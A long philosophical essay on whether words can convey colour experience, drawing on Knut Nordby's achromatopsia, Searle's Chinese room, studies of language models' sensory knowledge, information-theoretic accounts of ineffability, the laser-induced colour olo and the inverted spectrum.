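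These studies are small, but together they show that people can learn to use colour words, draw inferences with them and judge how similar colours are without ever seeing one. A blind person can learn a lot about shape or distance through touch and hearing, but almost nothing about colour, so most of this knowledge must come from language.

### A vision scientist who saw no colour

People born blind lack nearly all visual experience, so their case does not isolate the effect of missing colour. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist, could see shapes and movement but only in black, white and grey. His eyes apparently had no working cones, the cells that colour vision depends on. His *Vision in a Complete Achromat* describes how he managed.

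As a child he sorted his red blocks with the black ones and coloured the sky yellow or pink. People found it funny to make him name the colours of ties and tartans. In self-defence he memorised the colours of his clothes and learned rules about other things, such as that glass that looked very dark to him was usually cobalt blue and slightly lighter glass was usually bottle green. As an adult he used colour names whenever he knew them, because they made communication easier.

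Nordby could even identify some colours by sight. In his first year at school, the teacher put up cards with red vowels and black consonants, and the two colours looked the same to him. One dark morning, under electric light, the vowels suddenly looked dark grey. At about 14 he noticed that a red pattern on a tablecloth looked nearly white through a red plastic bowl, and he imagined fixing strips of coloured filter to his glasses so that he could name any colour himself.

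If the filters had worked, Nordby could have said which things were red by looking at them. Most people would still deny that he recognised red as they do, because he would have worked it out from shades of grey. The fourth ability on the list could therefore mean either naming colours correctly on sight or telling them apart by how they look in colour, and Nordby could never do the second. When two colleagues spent a day varying the colour of a test light and blocking every trick he tried, he did no better than chance.

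Nordby knew the physics of colour and the physiology of colour vision thoroughly, but wrote that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours". He had also learned from the history of art what colours symbolised, but that had not helped either. He was probably as close as a real person can come to Jackson's Mary in her black-and-white room.

Nordby's testimony shows that expert knowledge can leave a person feeling that he does not understand colour. It is weaker evidence about what he was missing, since he had never had it. He could only have learned from other people that colours have what he called an "essential character or quality". Hacker might say that Nordby could not see colours and that there was no further quality for him to understand.

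Nordby had less trouble describing his own vision. He compared it to watching a black-and-white film, and reminded readers that colours disappear as darkness falls. He also explained that bright light dazzled him and that he saw fine detail poorly. Readers who see colour can follow this fairly well because they have seen grey things, glare and blurred shapes. Nordby could not follow their descriptions of red in the same way, because nothing he had seen gave him a starting point.

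### Searle's clear cases of understanding

Someone might still suspect that blind speakers use visual words without understanding them. The best-known example of a person using language this way is the Chinese room, from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with English instructions for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the instructions to return answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word of them. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand Chinese merely by running a program, since he could follow the same program without understanding Chinese.

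Critics had objected that "understand" was too vague for Searle's argument, because there are many kinds and degrees of understanding. Searle agreed, but his argument needed only clear cases of understanding and of its absence. He said that he understood stories in English well, in French less well, in German even less well and in Chinese not at all, while his car and his adding machine understood nothing.

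Searle's clear cases are a good answer to the complaint about vagueness, since we can identify a bald man without knowing exactly how many hairs would stop him being bald. But they do not settle what to say about a blind person's grasp of "red", which lies somewhere between them. Searle's examples also suggest a single scale from less understanding to more, and colour words do not fit on one. Nordby knew far more about colour than most sighted people, yet any of them could choose a tie by colour better than he could, so neither he nor they understood colour words better overall.

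Another reply is that Searle's Chinese room example depends on an unstated link between understanding and experience. The room's answers are perfect, so they don't reveal a lack of understanding. Readers agree with Searle because they imagine sitting in the room, looking at marks that mean nothing to them. If that is what persuades them, they are treating a certain conscious experience as part of understanding, which is not among the premises of his 1980 argument. Searle came closer to stating it in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he argued that a state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious.

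A defender of Searle can point out that the man in the Chinese room also lacks ordinary abilities. If someone passed him a note in Chinese asking for a hamburger, he could not say in English what they wanted. This defence makes the example convincing without appealing to feelings, but it also shows how different blind speakers are from the man. A blind woman who hears that the traffic light is red can explain what that means and wait at the kerb.

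If understanding a word does require an experience, the experience of following what somebody says is enough. Blind speakers have that experience when they hear "red", just as sighted people have it when they hear "ultraviolet", although hardly anyone has seen ultraviolet light.

Some recent philosophers deny that language models mean anything, for reasons that do not apply to blind people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that what a word means on a particular occasion depends partly on what the speaker intends. Whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on which the speaker had in mind. They think language models have no such intentions, so the models' output has no literal meaning. But a blind woman who says that tomatoes are red intends to talk about their colour. Hattiangadi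 and Schoubye also accept that a speaker can use the name "Aristotle" competently without ever having had contact with him.

### What language models get from text

Blind people learn colour words from companions who correct them, and they have other senses. A large language model is a computer program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Trott explains in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* that models trained only on text represent a word by the other words that occur with it. Whether or not such a model understands anything, its answers can show how much information about sensory qualities people have put into writing.

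Early results suggested that language models can learn quite a lot about sensory qualities from text. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that models trained on text had recovered some of the structure of colour space. By 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues had used GPT-4 to predict human judgments about six kinds of sensory quality, including colour, loudness and taste.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a much wider vocabulary. They took existing human ratings of about 4,442 words and put the same questions to four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini). Seven scales covered general matters, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, six covered the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five covered movements of body parts. For each model and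 scale, they tested whether the model agreed with an individual person less well than two people agreed with each other. They found signs of this in 12 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 20 of 24 on the senses and 18 of 20 on movement.

All four of the good results for the senses came from GPT-4. Its developer trained it on images as well as text, and its largest improvements over GPT-3.5 tended to be on vision-related scales, so Xu and colleagues think that learning from images helped. However, GPT-4's taste ratings also matched individual people's about as well as those people's ratings matched each other, while GPT-3.5's had matched poorly. Images contain no tastes, so better use of text may explain part of the improvement. All four models are several generations old by late 2026, so their low scores do not establish the limits of what a model can learn from text.

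The ratings are also a limited measure, because a model could correctly rate "lemon" as something people experience strongly by taste without any information that lemons are sour.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, further trained a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on human ratings of this kind. The correlation between how the model and people grouped words by their sensory and bodily associations rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the figure for English words to 0.58. The model had received only words and numbers, so much of what it originally lacked was information that people can write down. But its ratings hardly improved when the researchers trained it on questions and answers about sensory information. The training on ratings may therefore have taught it one task without giving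 it a more general command of sensory words.

The text a language model learns from can include more than ordinary sentences. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 how strongly each of 71 colours goes with ideas such as strawberries, sleeping and justice. They identified the colours by hex codes, which web designers use to specify exact shades. GPT-4's ratings correlated strongly with those of people who had looked at the colours. The researchers point out that hex codes appear on web pages close to words about the things shown there. A model can therefore learn connections between words and precise shades that a blind child would rarely hear about in conversation.

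GPT-4's training on images complicates comparisons with blind people. Hauptman and colleagues gave GPT-4 their task about colourful objects, and its estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted participants. They describe their version as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4 also learned from images, so words alone may not explain the result. When asked to explain its estimate for instruction manuals, GPT-4 began its answer with "Most I've seen", a phrase that would be natural for a sighted person but was false of GPT-4.

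A model can also classify colours well without arranging them as people do. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) examined six fairly small models, five of them trained only on text. The researchers recorded the models' internal activity in response to descriptions of colours, such as "dark green", and measured whether descriptions of similar-looking colours produced similar activity. The match with a standard map of human colour vision scored between about 0 and 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. Yet the researchers could use the same activity to classify colours with up to 96.7 per cent accuracy. Larger models may do better, but the result is a good reason not to infer one ability from the other.

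Models may also have information about the senses without using it as people do, like the blind people who knew the colours of fruit but did not sort fruit by colour. Earlier studies found that some models could approximate people's ratings of how words relate to feelings and the senses. But *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that when researchers asked 21 models to list properties of abstract ideas, the models connected those ideas with sensations and feelings quite differently from people.

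### The word and the colour

A friend of Nordby's family believed he couldn't name colours because his parents had never taught him the words. She tried repeatedly to teach him, and finally admitted that he could not tell the colours apart. His wrong answers hadn't changed, but she now blamed his eyesight instead of his grasp of the words. People generally reason this way. If a sighted girl keeps fetching the green cup when her father asks for the red one, he will say that she hasn't learned the word "red", but he will stop saying so if she turns out to be colour-blind.

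Recognising red on sight seems to be good evidence that a sighted person understands the word, but understanding does not seem to require it. Nordby mentions an artist, Jonathan I., who lost his colour vision after a concussion, and nobody would suppose that he had forgotten what "red" means. Imagining red is not required either, since some people who see perfectly well cannot picture anything.

People can understand a word without knowing everything important about what it stands for, so understanding "red" may not require having once seen it, as Jonathan I. had before his accident. The best reason for thinking it does is that red things are the ones that look a certain way, so someone who doesn't know how they look seems to have missed the point of the word. But a man can understand the word "childbirth" and use it without mistakes, even if a woman who has just had a baby tells him that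 he doesn't understand childbirth, because she is talking about the experience rather than the word.

Nordby similarly complained that he did not understand colours, rather than colour words. He wrote about colour for other vision scientists, and they could follow him. He could not see colours, and so he also lacked whatever Mary lacks before she leaves her room. It seems more accurate to say that he was missing an experience than that he failed to understand a word.

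Nordby's knowledge of colour words would have been useful if doctors had been able to give him working cones. He already knew that the top traffic light is red and the bottom one green, so he could have learned to recognise both colours by looking at a traffic light.

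## Why descriptions of experience fall short

Knut Nordby, a vision scientist born without colour vision, read extensively about colour but could not learn from it what red looks like. Several philosophers and scientists think that such failures are real but have ordinary causes. If they are right, the way people perceive, remember and talk can explain why words fall short, and we need not suppose that experience contains special, indescribable facts.

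### A bird's cry and a torn box

Dennett denies that there are qualia, but he agrees that people cannot in practice describe some properties of what they experience. He imagines that he has never heard an osprey but has read in a field guide that its cry is "a series of short, sharp, cheeping whistles". The description rules out many bird calls but still fits many sounds that he could tell apart. One day he sees an osprey and hears it cry. He checks the field guide, finds the description accurate, and decides that a thousand words would not have done better. By hearing the cry, he has learned which of the sounds that fit the description an osprey makes.

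Dennett thinks that someone who hears an osprey's cry for the first time learns that something in his nervous system responds to it, rather than encountering a private quality that no words can capture. The listener doesn't yet know what else would produce the same response. He doesn't know whether a cry half an octave higher would also be an osprey's, or which small changes in the sound he would fail to notice. For now, he can refer to the property he detected only as the one he detected on that occasion. Dennett calls such properties "practically ineffable".

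Dennett's next example explains why pointing can succeed where description fails. Two spies who have never met can identify each other if each carries half of a torn Jell-O box, a trick made famous by the case of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. The torn edge is so irregular that nobody could make a matching piece from a description. If the spies had cut the box with a razor and a ruler, anyone could have copied the edge. The easiest way to specify the shape of one torn edge is to hold up the other half and say "the shape that fits this". Dennett thinks people do much the same when they attend to a smell and think "this". They use their own response to pick out a property of the thing they smell.

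The torn edge is still an ordinary shape. A good scanner could record it in detail, though the record would be tedious to read aloud.

People also take an experience to be indescribable because it seems to have no parts. Dennett invites readers to pluck the lowest string of a guitar. Many will hear a single sound that they can only call guitarish. Plucking the string again with a finger resting lightly on it above the octave fret produces a purer note an octave higher. When readers then return to the open string, they can hear the higher note within the original sound and describe what they hear as they would a chord. The higher note was there from the start, and the listeners were already using such overtones to tell a guitar from a lute.

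Wine tasters and musicians learn to pick out the parts of a taste or sound in the same way. Dennett concludes that there is always a limit to what a person can describe, but that training can move it, so we should not infer that any property is absolutely indescribable. His guitar string example counts against the view that a sound must be indescribable because it seems simple. However, his listeners learned to describe the sound by hearing one of its parts separately, not from a description.

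### Shades that people cannot remember

Memory imposes another limit. In 1995 the philosopher Diana Raffman described what she called the memory constraint. Metzinger and Walde explain it with two very similar shades, turquoise34 and turquoise35. A person who sees both at once can tell that they differ, but if she sees only one of them after a short break, she can't say which it is. According to their summary, the only exceptions are pure red, yellow, green and blue, which people can reliably recognise.

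Noticing finer differences than we can remember may have been useful to our ancestors. Someone choosing between ripe and rotten fruit needed to notice slight differences between things in front of her, but storing every shade she saw would have burdened her memory for little benefit.

A speaker who cannot recognise turquoise34 cannot use a name for it reliably from memory. Paint shops solve this problem with a numbered chart, which lets a customer order an exact shade and receive the right tin even if neither she nor the shopkeeper could pick out that shade the next day. Raffman's limit therefore applies to people without charts or instruments, and does not show that language cannot specify the shade.

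Metzinger and Walde go further, saying that people cannot even think about most exact shades, because having a concept of a shade requires being able to recognise it again. Roden, in *Nature's Dark Domain*, likewise counts these fine discriminations, which Metzinger calls "Raffman Qualia", among experiences that people may be unable to grasp by reflection. The conclusion that people cannot think about these shades seems too strong. A woman looking at two colour samples can think that the left one is slightly greener, and she may be right or wrong. She loses the ability to think about that exact shade only when the samples have gone. Metzinger and Walde themselves allow that brain measurements might one day show that someone is seeing the same shade as before, even when the person can't tell from memory.

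The memory constraint explains why a coffee drinker may be unable to describe the difference between two similar roasts a week after tasting them, but not why she can't describe the smell of coffee in general, which she recognises at once.

### Sensations without parts

Jakab thinks that words cannot convey even an easily recognised sensation such as pure red, because it has no parts for them to match. As Metzinger and Walde describe his view, an experience has parts only if the person can pick them out and could have each without the rest. Orange passes this test because it looks both reddish and yellowish, and people can see red or yellow separately. Pure red fails because, although a person can distinguish its hue from its brightness and saturation (how vivid it is), nobody can see a hue that has no brightness.

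On this account, a hearer can imagine an experience from a description only if the experience has parts, the hearer already knows a word for each part, and the hearer has had practice using the sense involved. The last condition explains why a person born blind cannot picture shapes immediately after surgeons restore her sight. A plain sensation works more like a warning light on a dashboard, which indicates only that something is present.

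Metzinger and Walde agree that descriptions cannot give people sensations such as red, but they doubt that a lack of parts is the reason. Suppose red were a blend of two simpler sensations. A speaker could list them, but the list would help only a hearer who already knew them. If those sensations had parts too, the same problem would arise again, and words still could not convey the last ingredients wherever the analysis stopped. Metzinger and Walde conclude that, however many parts a sensation had, words would convey only how the parts were arranged.

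This objection is weaker than it seems, because Jakab already requires the hearer to know the sensation's parts. A dictionary is similarly useless to a reader who knows none of its words. But the objection does shift the emphasis from what the sensation is made of to what the hearer has already experienced. Orange has parts, yet a description of it still fails for someone who has never seen red or yellow.

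A second objection comes from experiments with a Ganzfeld, a uniform field of light that fills a person's view. If the light is coloured, the colour typically fades within three to six minutes. In a study by the psychologist Walter Cohen, 80 per cent of reports after three minutes described a field with no colour. People compared what they saw to smoke or fog, and one said it was like being in a lemon pie. In another of his experiments, five of 16 observers stopped seeing altogether for a time, and one said, "I'm not even seeing blackness".

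Metzinger and Walde infer that nobody can experience red entirely on its own, so red is not a separable part of the colour orange. They regard colours as aspects of whole perceived things, such as an orange in someone's hand, rather than blocks from which the mind builds those things.

The Ganzfeld is a problem for Jakab's test because a blue triangle seems to fail it too. If nobody can see blue without some shape or background, people cannot experience blue separately, and Jakab can no longer use separable parts to explain why they can picture a blue triangle on request. He could relax the test and count anything that varies independently as a part. Blue and triangularity would then qualify, since there are blue squares and red triangles, but so would the hue, saturation and brightness of red, which would mean red has parts after all. He might still say that the hue itself is simple. The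 guitar string is a reason for caution even about that, since a sound that seemed simple turned out to have parts that listeners could learn to hear.

### Counting what gets lost

Ji and colleagues think that experience contains too much for words to convey, and they try to measure how much gets lost. They use the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Let X be the state someone is in, and let p(x) be the probability of each state x that it might be. The richness of X is its entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the state:

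H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If there are N equally likely states, this comes to log₂ N. Now let Y be what remains at some later stage, such as a memory or a word. The ineffability of X is the uncertainty about X that is left when Y is known:

H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

Here I(X;Y) is the amount of information that Y provides about X.

Suppose a woman is looking at one of a million equally likely shades. Her experience contains log₂ 1,000,000 bits, or about 19.93. She describes it with one of eleven equally likely colour words, always using the same word for the same shade. Her word carries log₂ 11 bits, or about 3.46, so about 16.47 bits are lost and her listener still has roughly 91,000 shades to choose from.

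In the model, information about an experience is first lost in working memory, which holds a few items for a few seconds, as the activity there settles into a stable pattern. If S is the experience, A the stable pattern and M the spoken message, then H(S|M), the uncertainty about S given M, is at least as large as H(S|A). Speech therefore cannot restore what memory has lost, and it usually loses more. A man who says he saw a fat cat leaves out its colour and pose even if he remembers both.

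Some evidence suggests that brains sort activity into a few patterns. Ji and colleagues cite a study of mice in which small groups of cells in the hearing area responded in one, two or three patterns, with abrupt switches between them. A computer program could identify sounds with 86.2 per cent accuracy from these patterns alone, compared with 87.3 per cent from the full activity. The sorting therefore lost almost none of the information the program needed to tell those sounds apart.

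The model may also explain why people feel that they experience more than they can say. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling briefly showed people a grid of letters and then asked for one row. They could usually report the four or so letters in whichever row he asked for, but not the other rows afterwards. They also said they had seen more letters than they could name. According to the model, their working memory held the letters in that row, a summary of the whole grid, and an estimate of how much the summary left out. They could therefore truthfully report that they had lost some detail without being able to say what it was.

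These results depend on several simplifying assumptions:

- A person's brain activity completely determines her experience.
- Only stable patterns in working memory are available for speech.
- Continuous brain activity can be treated as a set of distinct states.
- The speaker sends a single message, and the hearer asks no questions.

Because of the first assumption, the model cannot be used to argue against someone who denies physicalism. The second comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its different systems. The model also leaves open which brain states are conscious. If only the stable patterns are conscious, nothing in the experience is lost on the way to memory, and all the loss happens when the speaker chooses her words. The colour example simplifies further, because it ignores that some shades are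 more common than others and that people can combine words, as in "dark bluish green".

The speaker can also reduce the loss by saying more. If she had a catalogue that numbered the million shades, she could identify the right one with six digits, and H(X|Y) would fall to zero. The model explains why short, ordinary descriptions leave out so much, but it gives no reason to think that any particular detail is impossible to describe.

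### Concepts that language models can pass on

If descriptions of experience fall short only because they lack detail, a better message or a more capable hearer should help. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) begins with Wittgenstein's question of why we can't describe the aroma of coffee, then tests how well language models can pass concepts to one another.

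In one set of experiments, a model receives a written instruction, such as to mark jokes that end with a surprise, and labels a set of texts. A second model sees the texts and labels and tries to write an instruction that would produce those labels. The first model then follows this reconstructed instruction on new texts. The more closely its labels match those produced by the original instruction, the better the concept has been communicated. The researchers measured 1,270 concepts from eight areas, including humour, creative writing and peer review, using 14 models of different sizes. They also searched for the best possible instruction for each concept.

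They then examined whether more capable models transmitted concepts better. Their standard was how well the best three models passed on simple rules that a computer program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. By this standard, the models could already transmit 321 concepts, and another 884 were still improving. The remaining 65 levelled off below the standard. These were more likely than the others to depend on identity or social groups, as a community's in-jokes do. GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14 models, did not reach the standard on any of the 65, and adding examples to the instructions barely helped.

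Humans often do better on the same concepts. Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and people agreed moderately or highly on 76 per cent of those. Trained coders, for instance, agreed well about which television scenes were parodies. But among 679 concepts that the models could transmit or were getting better at transmitting, people agreed poorly on 53 per cent. The researchers conclude that the limits depend on the type of model and do not show that a concept is impossible to articulate.

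Their conclusion is plausible, but the comparison with humans is not quite fair. Two people can agree that a scene is a parody without being able to say what makes it one, so their agreement does not show that either could teach the concept in words. The sorting is also uncertain for some concepts. When the researchers resampled their data, 163 of the 1,270 concepts had less than a 60 per cent chance of staying in the same group.

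These results bear only indirectly on sensations, because every concept was a feature of written texts that both models could read. In a similar test with coffee, two people would sniff the same row of cups, and one would try to work out which cups the other called "burnt". But philosophers are interested in a hearer who has never smelled coffee and has no cup. The study does support the idea that communication depends on what speaker and hearer already share. It also suggests that more capable models and better instructions do not always make up for a lack of shared background.

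### Red and green for a person born blind

The explanations based on lost detail face a serious objection. They can explain why a speaker fails to convey an exact shade of turquoise, but not why words fail to convey even the difference in look between red and green, which most sighted people see at a glance, to a person born blind. She can learn from descriptions which things are red or green and which other colours each resembles, but not how the two differ in look.

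If a light is equally likely to be red or green, its colour carries one bit of information, and the word "red" conveys that bit completely. A blind woman who hears the word knows which colour the light is. If someone reads her the six-digit number of an exact shade, she has all the information needed to identify it, and she could pass the number on to a painter, who would mix the right colour. By this measure, colours are fully effable to her, yet she still does not know what they look like.

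The other explanations do not fill this gap as they stand. A field guide can narrow down the possible sounds for a hearing reader, but a reader deaf from birth has no sounds in mind to narrow down. Raffman's limit does not apply either, because pure red and pure green are among the few colours that people can remember.

Ji and colleagues recognise that one person's thoughts can carry information about another's without resembling them. If Bob nearly always thought about Beethoven when Alice talked about tennis, an observer could work out Alice's thoughts from Bob's, but their thoughts would be nothing alike. Ji and colleagues therefore prefer to measure communication between people with Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a state, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest such program when y is already available.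 The ineffability of Alice's experience for Bob is then the length of the shortest program that reconstructs it from her message and how his brain works.

They show that, on average, this length has an upper limit:

average K(s | m, Bob) ≤ H(S | m) + K(Alice | Bob) + c

Here s is Alice's experience and m is her message. H(S|m) is the uncertainty that the message leaves even for someone who knows how Alice's brain works, and K(Alice|Bob) measures how hard it is to reconstruct the workings of her brain from his. The term c is a constant. Bob needs little extra information to understand Alice if their brains are similar, but if he has been blind from birth, the difference between their brains may be very large, and the limit may be too.

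The formula sets a high upper limit on how ineffable colour is to Bob, but the actual value could be low. The model also implies that every experience has a complete, finite description, which could in principle be sent even to someone with nothing in common with Alice. Bob might then have a complete description of what happens in Alice's brain when she sees red. Like Mary in her black-and-white room, he would apparently still not know what red looks like.

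The best reply is that Bob lacks a capacity that more information would not supply. Ji and colleagues point out that knowing how a brain should respond to red is different from having a brain that can respond that way. If someone sends a colour photograph to a printer that holds only black ink, the whole file arrives but the picture comes out grey. The printer would need coloured ink to reproduce the colours, however long the file was. Similarly, a description can specify the state of Alice's brain without putting Bob's brain into that state.

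This reply applies to the difference between red and green as well as the difference between two shades of turquoise. A sighted person who reads about an unfamiliar shade can often imagine it by adjusting colours she has already seen. Bob has no colours to adjust, so he can't imagine a large difference any more than a small one. Jakab's conditions lead to the same conclusion, since a word can call up a sensation only in someone who has already had it and linked it to the word. Similarly, in the torn box example, "the shape that fits this" identifies an edge for the person holding the matching half, but it doesn't help someone on the telephone who has never seen either piece.

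A critic can object that Bob seems to be ignorant of something, whereas the printer is not. The answer depends on what kind of knowledge Bob lacks. Ji and colleagues think their model fits best with Lewis's view that Mary gains an ability, and on that view Bob need not be missing any fact. Someone who thinks he is missing a fact can accept that words cannot put his brain into the right state, and still ask why he must be in that state to know the fact. The model does not explain this, or why the state feels like anything.

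Still, the reply weakens the argument that physicalism is false because experience is ineffable. If seeing red is a physical process in the brain, we should expect that describing it to Bob won't give him the experience, because hearing a description of a process does not normally make it happen. So the failure of description is no evidence that seeing red involves anything more than that process. Bob can, however, learn from words how red compares with other colours, and some philosophers think that a complete set of comparisons would leave nothing out.

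## Whether comparisons can capture a colour completely

In April 2025, researchers from Berkeley and Seattle announced that five people had seen a colour outside the normal range of human vision. Everyone else has to rely on descriptions, which mostly compare it with familiar colours. It is therefore a good test of how much comparisons can convey.

Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, describe a colour they named olo. The eye has three types of cone cell, S, M and L, which respond most to short, middle and long wavelengths of light. Their ranges overlap, so any light that excites M cones also excites L cones, S cones or both. To try to excite M cones alone, the researchers identified the type of each cone in a small patch of a person's retina, tracked the patch with infrared light as the eye moved, and fired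 100,000 laser pulses a second, aiming only at the M cones. The name "olo" refers to the intended ratio of L, M and S activity, 0:1:0. The researchers estimate that neighbouring cells caught about two-thirds of the light the cones absorbed, so nobody has seen olo at exactly that ratio.

The five participants made 222 colour matches, some for olo and others for colours produced by the same method. To match olo with laser light of nearly a single wavelength, all of them had to add white to olo. The matching wavelengths were between 501 and 512 nanometres, which produce the most saturated teals that people normally see. Since white makes a colour less saturated, undiluted olo must be more saturated than those teals. The participants rated olo's saturation 4 out of 4, and that of the laser colours of matching hue 2.9 on average. They volunteered the names "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and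 "green, a little blue".

Khalil points out in *Scientists claim to have discovered 'new colour' no one has seen before* that three of the participants co-wrote the paper. They had reason to hope for something remarkable, but hope alone would not explain why what the participants saw depended on where the laser pulses landed. On some trials, mixed in at random, the researchers made the pulses land two cones away from their targets, and the participants saw roughly the laser's ordinary colour.

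Scientists disagree about whether olo is a new colour. The vision scientist John Barbur told the Guardian, as quoted in the NZ Herald, that olo "is not a new colour", only a more saturated green. In Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), the vision expert John Mollon says that olo is not a new hue and that people have probably seen such a colour before. Staring at the complementary colour and then looking at a blue-green light might push the same retinal cells beyond their usual range, but Mollon adds that only an experiment could show whether the result would match olo.

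Ren Ng, who co-wrote the study and took part in it, compares seeing olo to living among pastel pinks and then seeing a red shirt for the first time. Ball, in *Critical Mass*, thinks the team can fairly call the colour new because nothing in nature excites the cones in this way, although the brain evidently treats the signal as a kind of green. Apart from Mollon's question about adaptation, the two sides largely agree on the facts. They disagree about whether a new colour needs a new hue or only greater saturation.

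Few people are likely to settle the matter by seeing olo themselves. In August 2026, Kornaraki put the number who had seen it at seven (*Το χρώμα που έχουν δει μόλις επτά άνθρωποι*).

### Hume's missing shade of blue

A reader of these reports knows olo's approximate hue, how saturated it is and what it matches when diluted. Scientific American's *This Impossible New Color Is So Rare* also explains how to imagine it. The reader starts with the teal that web designers write as #00ffcc, keeps the hue steady and increases the saturation as far as the screen allows, then continues to the teal of a laser pointer and beyond.

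David Hume considered an easier case in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He imagined a man who has seen every shade of blue except one. If someone lays out the others in order from the deepest to the lightest, the man will notice a gap where two neighbouring shades differ more than the rest. Hume thought the man could fill the gap from imagination. This was an exception to Hume's rule that simple ideas are copies of earlier impressions, but he considered it too unusual to justify giving up the rule.

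Hume's man has a known shade on each side of the gap, but a reader trying to imagine olo has known colours on only one side and must continue the series past its end. The reader can easily go wrong, because a colour's hue can appear to shift as its saturation changes. Fong and colleagues warn that undiluted olo may therefore not have exactly the hue of the wavelength that matched it. A reader who follows the instructions and keeps the hue steady could imagine a slightly different colour, and couldn't discover the error without the laser.

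Even the researchers could not predict olo's appearance from what they knew about cones. Ng said they had expected an unprecedented signal, but "we didn't know what the brain would do with it". This is not evidence that olo's appearance is non-physical, because the researchers knew far less about the brain than Jackson's Mary does.

A reader may therefore lack an accurate mental picture of olo, or have one without knowing that it is accurate. Either way, she is much better placed to imagine olo than Knut Nordby was to imagine red, because he had never seen any colour to start from. But a description can be complete even if some hearers cannot use it, so it remains open whether comparisons with every other colour would leave out anything about olo itself.

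### How similarity judgements become a map

Psychologists can collect such comparisons systematically by asking participants to rate how alike two colours are, pick the odd one out of three, or arrange colours so that similar ones are close together, as Fleming and Shea explain in *Quality space computations for consciousness*. The results fill a table with an entry for every pair of colours. A computer can then use a technique called multidimensional scaling to look for an arrangement of points whose distances fit the table. This arrangement is a similarity space, in which nearer points stand for sensations that people judge more alike.

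Suppose a woman rates the difference between red and yellow as 5, and gives the same rating to yellow and green, green and blue, and blue and red. She rates the difference between red and green as 7, and also that between yellow and blue. The corners of a square with sides of 5 fit these ratings almost perfectly, since its diagonals are 5√2, or about 7.07. Four points on a line cannot fit them. The square is a simple colour circle, derived only from her judgements. A full map of colours needs three dimensions, for hue, brightness and saturation.

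These maps are useful whatever one thinks about qualia. Fleming and Shea describe how researchers can use activity in either of two visual areas, V1 and V4, to work out which colour someone is seeing. But only V4's patterns of activity resemble each other in the way the colours do. This suggests that V4, but not V1, is part of the basis of colour experience.

Structuralism is the much stronger claim that an experience's relations to other experiences make it the type it is, such as an experience of red. The philosopher Austen Clark defended an account of this kind in *Sensory Qualities* (1993), which identifies a colour quality by its place in the order of similarities. If structuralism is true, a complete set of comparisons would state everything that makes olo the colour it is.

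Fleming and Shea stress that the method can succeed even if structuralism is false. They also discuss two more limited ideas about what people experience. The first is that a person experiences relations only between the qualities present to her at the time, such as the contrast between a tomato and the leaf beside it. The second is that the whole space of experiences she could have affects how each one feels. They compare this to the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where the user is in relation to everywhere else on the screen. On the second idea, a flash of light would have no particular colour for a creature incapable of any other experience.

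The second idea concerns experiences a person could have as well as those she has had. If it is right, olo may have been part of the participants' colour space all along, although no natural light could make them see it.

### Swapping red and green on a hue circle

Locke's inverted spectrum is a test of structuralism. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, describes a version in which a tomato looks to one person the way fresh grass looks to another, and vice versa. Both have learned to call tomatoes "red". If all their colour experiences are also related to one another in the same ways, structuralism implies that their experiences do not differ. Anyone who thinks they could still differ has to reject structuralism.

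A hue circle shows why comparisons might fail to reveal an inversion. Put red at 0 degrees, yellow at 90, green at 180 and blue at 270. The distance between two hues at angles a and b is the shorter way round:

d(a, b) = the smaller of |a − b| and 360 − |a − b|

Now replace each angle a with 180 − a, adding 360 if the result is negative. Red and green change places, while yellow and blue stay where they are. Orange, at 45 degrees, changes places with a yellowish green at 135. Every distance remains the same, as these examples show:

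| Original pair | Distance | Pair after the swap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 45 | Green and yellowish green | 45 |
| Red and blue | 90 | Green and blue | 90 |
| Orange and blue | 135 | Yellowish green and blue | 135 |
| Red and green | 180 | Green and red | 180 |

Mathematicians call a mapping of this kind a symmetry of the space. The circle has infinitely many, because rotating it by any angle is also a symmetry. If Ann tells Ben only how her hues compare with each other, her description will fit his hues equally well whether or not red and green are swapped, so he could not work out from it which of his colours her red corresponds to.

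The circle also raises a problem within one person's experience. Red and green have the same pattern of relations to the rest of the circle, but Ann can see that they look different. If a quality is nothing more than its pattern of relations, red and green should seemingly be the same quality.

A structuralist can reply that two colours with matching roles are still two because they are 180 degrees apart on the colour circle, and no colour is any distance from itself. Similarly, the ends of an unmarked stick are alike in every relation to the stick, but there are still two of them. This explains how Ann can have two such colours, but not which of Ben's colours is the same as her red. A structuralist will answer that asking this is like asking which end of one unmarked stick corresponds to the left end of another.

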